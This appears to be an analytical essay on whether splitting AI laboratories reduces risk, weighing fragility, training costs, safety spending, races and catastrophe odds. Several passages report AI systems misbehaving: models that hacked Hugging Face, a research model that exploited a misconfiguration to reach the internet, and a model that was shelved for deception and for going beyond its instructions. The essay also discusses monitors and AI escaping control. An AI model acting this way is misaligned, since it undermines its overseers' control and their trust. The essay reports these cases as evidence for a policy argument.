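Statistics offers a rough way to say how many they are worth. If N models have errors of equal size and every pair of models has a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers reduces the random error as much as averaging

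N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With ρ at 0, five models are worth five. With ρ at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, they are worth about 1.7, and no number of additional models could bring the total above two. Kim and colleagues' 60% is a rate of agreement and can't be used as ρ in this formula. But if the correlation is substantial, breaking up the laboratories would do little to protect users from shared errors unless the new ones also trained their models differently.

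### Fragility and concentrated power

Many objections to the concentration of AI have little to do with fragility. David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, warns in Fortune (2026) about a few firms deciding what everyone else may build. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power has become concentrated in the industry, almost overnight and almost by accident (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026). Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a safety-conscious laboratory or a benevolent AI.

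These worries would remain even if the laboratories never failed. A company whose models were always available and always right would be less dangerous to its users in Taleb's sense, but people would probably rely on it more, which would give its owners more power. Similarly, Konwinski objects less to Anthropic's decision about its abandoned policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make that decision.

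The two problems can also require different remedies. Ten laboratories with different owners would spread power more widely, but they could still all fail together if they used the same chips and their models made the same mistakes. The takeover that Schneier and Sanders propose might keep a bankrupt laboratory's models running for the people who depend on them, and it would give the government control of those models.

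## Whether scale and safety spending outweigh the risk

Someone could accept Taleb's mathematics and still prefer large AI laboratories, because they can pay for expensive models and perhaps for better safeguards. If an accident at any laboratory could harm everyone, more laboratories might also mean more chances of disaster.

### The cost of training

Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, the same however many people use the model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, a trend that would take it past $1 billion by 2027. Konwinski estimates that the full cost of a leading model in 2026 is already in the billions of dollars.

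Splitting up a large laboratory would either sacrifice some of its capability or make that capability far more expensive. Suppose a government splits a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on training into ten. If the ten share the old budget, each has $200 million, roughly what the leaders were spending two and a half years earlier. Better chips and methods would let them do more with that money than the leaders could then, as DeepSeek's cheap model showed, but they would probably still fall behind. If each spends $2 billion instead, together they pay $20 billion for ten similar models.

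Taleb replies that savings from size must be weighed against rare large losses. Suppose that every laboratory, whatever its size, has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and that b is 1.5. Splitting the large laboratory into ten then cuts the expected loss by 68%. If the split added $18 billion a year in training costs, it would be justified only if an accident at the large laboratory would cost at least about $2.6 trillion, roughly Italy's annual output.

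Taleb would probably object to the 1%, since there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate it. The lack of a record makes the savings from size look safer than they are, but it also makes it hard to show that splitting would be worth $18 billion a year.

A cheaper option is to train a model once and let many companies run copies of it. This keeps most of the economies of scale, and a failure at one company's data centre cuts off only that company's users. But the copies would have every flaw of the original, so users would be even more exposed to shared errors than with separately trained models.

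### How much more careful a large laboratory must be

Safety also has fixed costs, so small laboratories may have more accidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of these costs. Automated monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft and other dangerous behaviour by models in training. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

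OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that this overhead will make it harder for new companies to enter the industry. But a 20% increase is proportional, so it is no heavier for a small laboratory than for a large one. Small laboratories are burdened more by having to design the monitors, rebuild their systems to isolate the models, and keep staff available at all hours. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so doing it for three teams takes about thirteen. That is a tiny share of the staff at a company with thousands of employees, but about a quarter of the staff at a laboratory of fifty.

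How many more accidents could small laboratories have before splitting stopped being worthwhile? Let p be the large laboratory's accident rate, meaning its chance of a serious accident in a year, and let q be the rate at each of N small ones. The large laboratory's expected loss is p × kx^b. By the splitting formula, the small laboratories' expected losses add up to

q × N^(1−b) × kx^b

This total is smaller than the large laboratory's expected loss only if

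q/p < N^(b−1)

The table gives the break-even point, as a multiple of the large laboratory's accident rate.

| Value of b | Two small laboratories | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose the harm from an accident grows as a laboratory's size raised to the power b. If b is 1.5, ten small laboratories cause less expected harm than one large laboratory of the same total size, as long as each has less than about 3.2 times the large one's accident rate. If b is 1, splitting the large laboratory increases expected harm if it raises the accident rate at all. Taleb thinks weak controls were not the main problem at Société Générale, so he would presumably expect size to make little difference to the accident rate.

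### Whether size buys safety

Nobody has good figures for accident rates at AI laboratories, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades their precautions. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed.

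The two lowest-ranked companies are small compared with OpenAI or Google, which partly supports the objection. But Google and Meta are among the richest companies in the world, and both ranked below Anthropic, with Meta in fourth place. xAI became part of Musk's much larger rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and fell from fourth place to seventh in the next index. The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

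Many of the faults the panel identified would also be cheap to fix. The panel asks OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's safety advisory group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It asks Mistral and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks. The low cost of these changes suggests that the companies' willingness to act explains more of the gap than their budgets do.

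The grades can't supply a value for q/p, because they mix technical tests with governance and transparency. As eWeek points out, they don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use. A company that publishes a good policy and ignores it could score higher than a careful company that publishes nothing.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence that a large laboratory can bear the expense and delay of caution. In August, after its models had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, and OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

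OpenAI began a second pause in September, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. It resumed the training on 1 October with extra safeguards, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. During the pause, it also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

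OpenAI has also begun to introduce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Airlines and nuclear operators already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

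A company with other models to sell can bear such delays more easily than a start-up that depends on its next release. But OpenAI, despite its size, took these steps only after its models had caused trouble. KSL reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, and that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had just found new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not follow its example in August. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

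Anthropic may have been right, and a laboratory that needs no pause is safer than one that does. These accidents also give reason to doubt that small laboratories are more dangerous than large ones. A small laboratory with poor safeguards might have a lower accident rate if its models aren't capable enough to break into other companies' systems. That advantage would disappear as its models improved.

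### When one accident could harm everyone

The calculations so far assume that a smaller laboratory has smaller accidents. That is reasonable for an outage, which affects only a laboratory's own users and those who share its suppliers. It is much less reasonable for an AI system that escapes human control, or for a stolen model that helps someone make a biological weapon. If such an accident could harm everyone wherever it started, the harm wouldn't depend on the laboratory's size. In the formula, b would be 0, and splitting one laboratory into N would multiply the expected harm by N.

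Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. With five independent laboratories, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Over ten years, the risk is about 10% with one laboratory and 39% with five. For their combined risk to match that of a single laboratory, each of the five would need to reduce its annual risk to 0.2%.

Shared causes of failure weaken the case for small units elsewhere, but here they limit the risk added by having more laboratories. If all five laboratories would fail in the same year for the same reason, the risk stays at 1%, because the world can suffer the catastrophe only once. The real figure probably lies between 1% and the 4.9% expected if they failed independently, since laboratories share methods and suppliers but have different staff and safeguards.

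Even a tiny risk of catastrophe can outweigh the benefit of splitting a large laboratory. If the laboratory's ordinary accidents have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, splitting it into ten saves $680 million of that, with b at 1.5 and equal accident rates. But splitting also multiplies the expected cost of catastrophe by almost ten, which cancels the saving if that cost was originally more than about $76 million a year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe exceeds that threshold, because its expected cost is $100 million a year.

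Taleb's later work supports this objection. In their paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb and colleagues distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. If an activity could cause irreversible global harm, which they call ruin, they argue that people should avoid it unless science is nearly certain that it is safe, and that its proponents must prove that it is safe.

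Small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin and survives may think it reasonable to take it again, but over ten thousand such risks the chance of ruin is 63%. The risk accumulates faster with more laboratories. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a catastrophe is more likely than not within 69 years with one laboratory, and within 14 years with five independent ones.

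The paper concerns genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, so applying it to AI requires the further claim that AI could cause ruin. If it could, the principle would count against the single laboratory too. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite and say that people must treat any genuine risk of it as inevitable. By that standard, a 1% risk is as unacceptable as a 4.9% risk, and there should be no laboratories until someone can show that the work is safe. The principle is therefore a poor guide for choosing between one laboratory and five, although anyone forced to choose would presumably prefer 69 years to 14.

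### Racing

More laboratories might also make each one less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

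A team without rivals can choose complete safety, but the leader in a race can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, teams know one another's skill, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the second team. That lead averages one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Splitting up a leading laboratory would be particularly dangerous in this model because it would both add competitors and remove the lead.

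These percentages come from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Extra teams can even lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and hardly minds who wins, because the best of five teams is usually more skilled than the best of two and has room to be more cautious. The danger therefore depends on both how many competitors there are and how hostile they are to one another.

Some evidence from the industry fits the model. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their AI systems approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's pauses fit the model less well, because it stopped some of its work while its rivals carried on.

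### One project or several

If racing is the problem, one remedy is to merge the competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States government will end up running a single project to build superintelligence. He thinks that private companies can't protect their secrets from foreign spies, and that a healthy lead over China would leave time to work on safety.

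In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) are more doubtful about merging Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might push China to race harder. The government could protect one project better than several, but it would also be a more tempting target. They tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because it would put so much power in one place.

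Several projects can also check one another's work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. A single project that misjudged a risk would have no rival to notice the mistake. But outsiders can do some of this checking without building frontier models, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. And a rival that finds a mistake may not be able to stop the company that made it. If the harm a laboratory could cause doesn't depend on its size, five laboratories are safer than one only if their mutual checks cut each one's risk to less than a fifth of the single laboratory's.

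The case for several projects is stronger if they can contain one another's accidents. If one laboratory's AI escaped control, the others might use their own systems to find and block it, which would be easier if the laboratory were small and had few computers. Harm would then depend on the laboratory's size, and b would be above 0. The other laboratories' systems wouldn't help against a biological weapon that spread before anyone could respond. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether defenders could act in time.

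Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is building a decentralised AI network through the organisation SingularityNET, would spread AI much more widely than among several companies. He argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* that an open network is probably safer than AI locked inside a big company or government laboratory. He concedes a serious weakness in this approach, since someone could copy part of the network and replace its beneficial goals with harmful ones.

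He proposes making the dangerous abilities impossible to steal. The network would split the component that chooses the next reasoning step into encrypted pieces stored on many machines. The machines would compute each decision together without any of them holding the whole component. A thief who copied the data on a few machines would get something too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Goertzel acknowledges that people with legitimate access could still misuse the network, that an attacker could train an imitation on its answers, and that the protection would be incomplete in the network's early days. He also describes the mathematics as just getting started. He has a financial and professional interest in the approach.

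His proposal also differs from splitting up a laboratory because the network would have many owners but work as one AI system. That could spread power and make theft harder without increasing the number of systems that might cause a catastrophe. It would also expose everyone who relied on the network to the same mistakes.
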